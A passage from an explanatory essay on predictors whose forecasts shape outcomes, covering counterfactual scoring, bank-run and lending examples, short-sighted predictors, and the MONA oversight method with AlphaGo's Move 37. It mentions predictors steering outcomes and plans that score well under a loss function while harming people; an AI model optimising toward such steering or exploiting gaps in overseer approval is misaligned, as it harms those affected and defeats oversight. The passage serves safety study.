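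This error is not steering, because nothing selected it for its later benefits, and an error in the other direction would have been just as likely to persist. But that distinction does not help the shops that raised their prices. To detect the problem, the service needs a record of what it published and some shops that did not see its forecasts. Counterfactual scoring provides both, whereas consequence-invariant training does not by itself require a comparison group.

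A predictor with no stake in the outcome can also perpetuate a bad one. In the bank-run example, a short-sighted newspaper that keeps forecasting 90% is accurate every time. An equally informed rival will also forecast 90%, and neither can improve its relative score by changing. Counterfactual scoring might break the pattern. If the chance of a run would be 30% without a published forecast, publishing 30% leads to a lower rate, because 30% is below the tipping point of 60%. But if depositors remember earlier forecasts and the chance stays above 60% even when no forecast is published, a run remains likely. Choosing between accurate forecasts then requires a criterion other than accuracy, such as the harm that Bengio and colleagues' program would consider.

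### Foresight worth keeping

A predictor with γ = 0 also gives up long-term plans that correct errors. A short-sighted bank never makes an exploratory loan, and a police department that plans only for today may never visit a neighbourhood it has wrongly judged safe.

Someone outside the predictor can order the experiment instead. In the earlier lending example, an exploratory loan has an expected loss of 0.033. A risk officer using the approval method could add 0.05 to the loan's value for what the bank will learn, which is enough to make a one-step bank lend. Similarly, a police chief could send some patrols to randomly chosen areas. The predictor stays short-sighted, and people decide openly how much accuracy or profit to give up and who bears the risk.

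This works only for plans whose value an overseer can recognize in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Forbidding such moves would clearly weaken play in Go, where the rules define winning exactly. But a predictor's loss function leaves out much of what people care about, so a plan that nobody understands may score well while harming them. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues considered that risk small enough to advise against using MONA on the systems of the time. They developed it for much more capable ones.
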